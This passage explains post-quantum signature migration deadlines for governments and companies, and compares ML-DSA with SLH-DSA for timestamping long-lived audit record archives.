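Several governments and companies have set dates for replacing RSA and elliptic curves. The dates below come from Otto, Anthropic and Hurst, except for the last row, which comes from NIST's draft report IR 8547 of November 2024.

| Date | Who | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Buyers for US national security systems, under the NSA's CNSA 2.0 rules | New purchases must use quantum-resistant algorithms |
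| First half of 2027 | Anthropic and OpenAI | They plan to finish moving their own systems, with critical ones earlier |
| 2030 | US federal agencies | They must complete the move, under a 2026 executive order that brought the deadline forward from 2035 |
| 1 January 2031 | UK organisations with high-value data, critical systems or complex dependencies | They should have finished their most important migration work |
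| After 2035 | Users of NIST's standards | NIST would no longer allow RSA or elliptic-curve signatures |

IR 8547 would also discourage the weaker versions, such as RSA with 2,048-bit keys, after 2030. The executive order has superseded IR 8547's final date for federal agencies.

These dates mark when organisations should stop using the old methods, but not when archives should renew old records. A developer that moves all its systems to new signatures in 2027 will still have audit records from 2026 with old signatures. An auditor who receives a record in early 2027 should check which kind of signature it has, because the developer may not have finished the move.

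Waiting until 2030 to renew a timestamp has little advantage, since one new signature can cover a whole archive. The archive should also keep working copies of the old verification programs, because the expert will still need to check T₁ in 2036, and ordinary software may no longer support ECDSA by then.

### ML-DSA or SLH-DSA?

NIST published two post-quantum signature standards in August 2024. ML-DSA depends on structured lattices, while SLH-DSA depends only on hash functions. The table compares their most secure versions, using the smaller of SLH-DSA's two signature formats, with ECDSA:

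| | ECDSA on P-256 | ML-DSA-87 | SLH-DSA-256s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | 64 bytes | 4,627 bytes | 29,792 bytes |
| Public key | 64 bytes | 2,592 bytes | 64 bytes |
| Hardness assumption | Discrete logarithms | Module-LWE and a related lattice problem | Security of the hash function |

The idea behind SLH-DSA can be shown by signing a single bit. The signer picks two secret strings, x₀ and x₁, and publishes their hashes. To sign a 0, the signer reveals x₀, and to sign a 1, x₁. Anyone can hash the revealed string and compare the result with the published hash, but a forger would have to find a string that matches the other hash. Each pair is safe to use only once, so SLH-DSA arranges a huge number of short-lived keys in layers of Merkle trees, and its public key contains the top root. Making one signature in the format above takes about three million hash calls. That is a heavy load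 for a website that signs thousands of connections a second, but a negligible one for a timestamping authority that signs one root an hour.

SLH-DSA has a further advantage for timestamps because the tree under the signature already depends on a hash function. A signature built from the same function adds no new mathematical problem that could turn out to be easy. ML-DSA adds a dependence on structured lattice problems being hard. SMBlog takes Anthropic's November result as a sign that structured lattices are weaker than unstructured ones. Valsorda considers ML-DSA sound and is reassured that the AI companies looked for attacks and found nothing better.

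The choice between ML-DSA and SLH-DSA may depend on how long the signatures must remain trustworthy. ML-DSA is a reasonable choice for a web server, which can change its keys when a weakness becomes public. An archive can also protect its timestamps against a public weakness if it renews them in time. A secret weakness would be much worse for the archive, because a forger could add false timestamps before the next renewal. SLH-DSA is therefore the better choice for records that must last.

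Some auditors may have to use ML-DSA anyway. Valsorda notes that CNSA 2.0 allows no other general-purpose signature and requires the largest version of ML-DSA. An authority can sign each root with both schemes, so that a forger would have to break both. The two signatures together take about 34 kilobytes, however many audit records the tree contains.

Neither scheme protects against someone who steals the authority's signing keys and uses them to sign false dates. The expert can catch that fraud only by comparing the timestamp with a root that other people saved in 2026.
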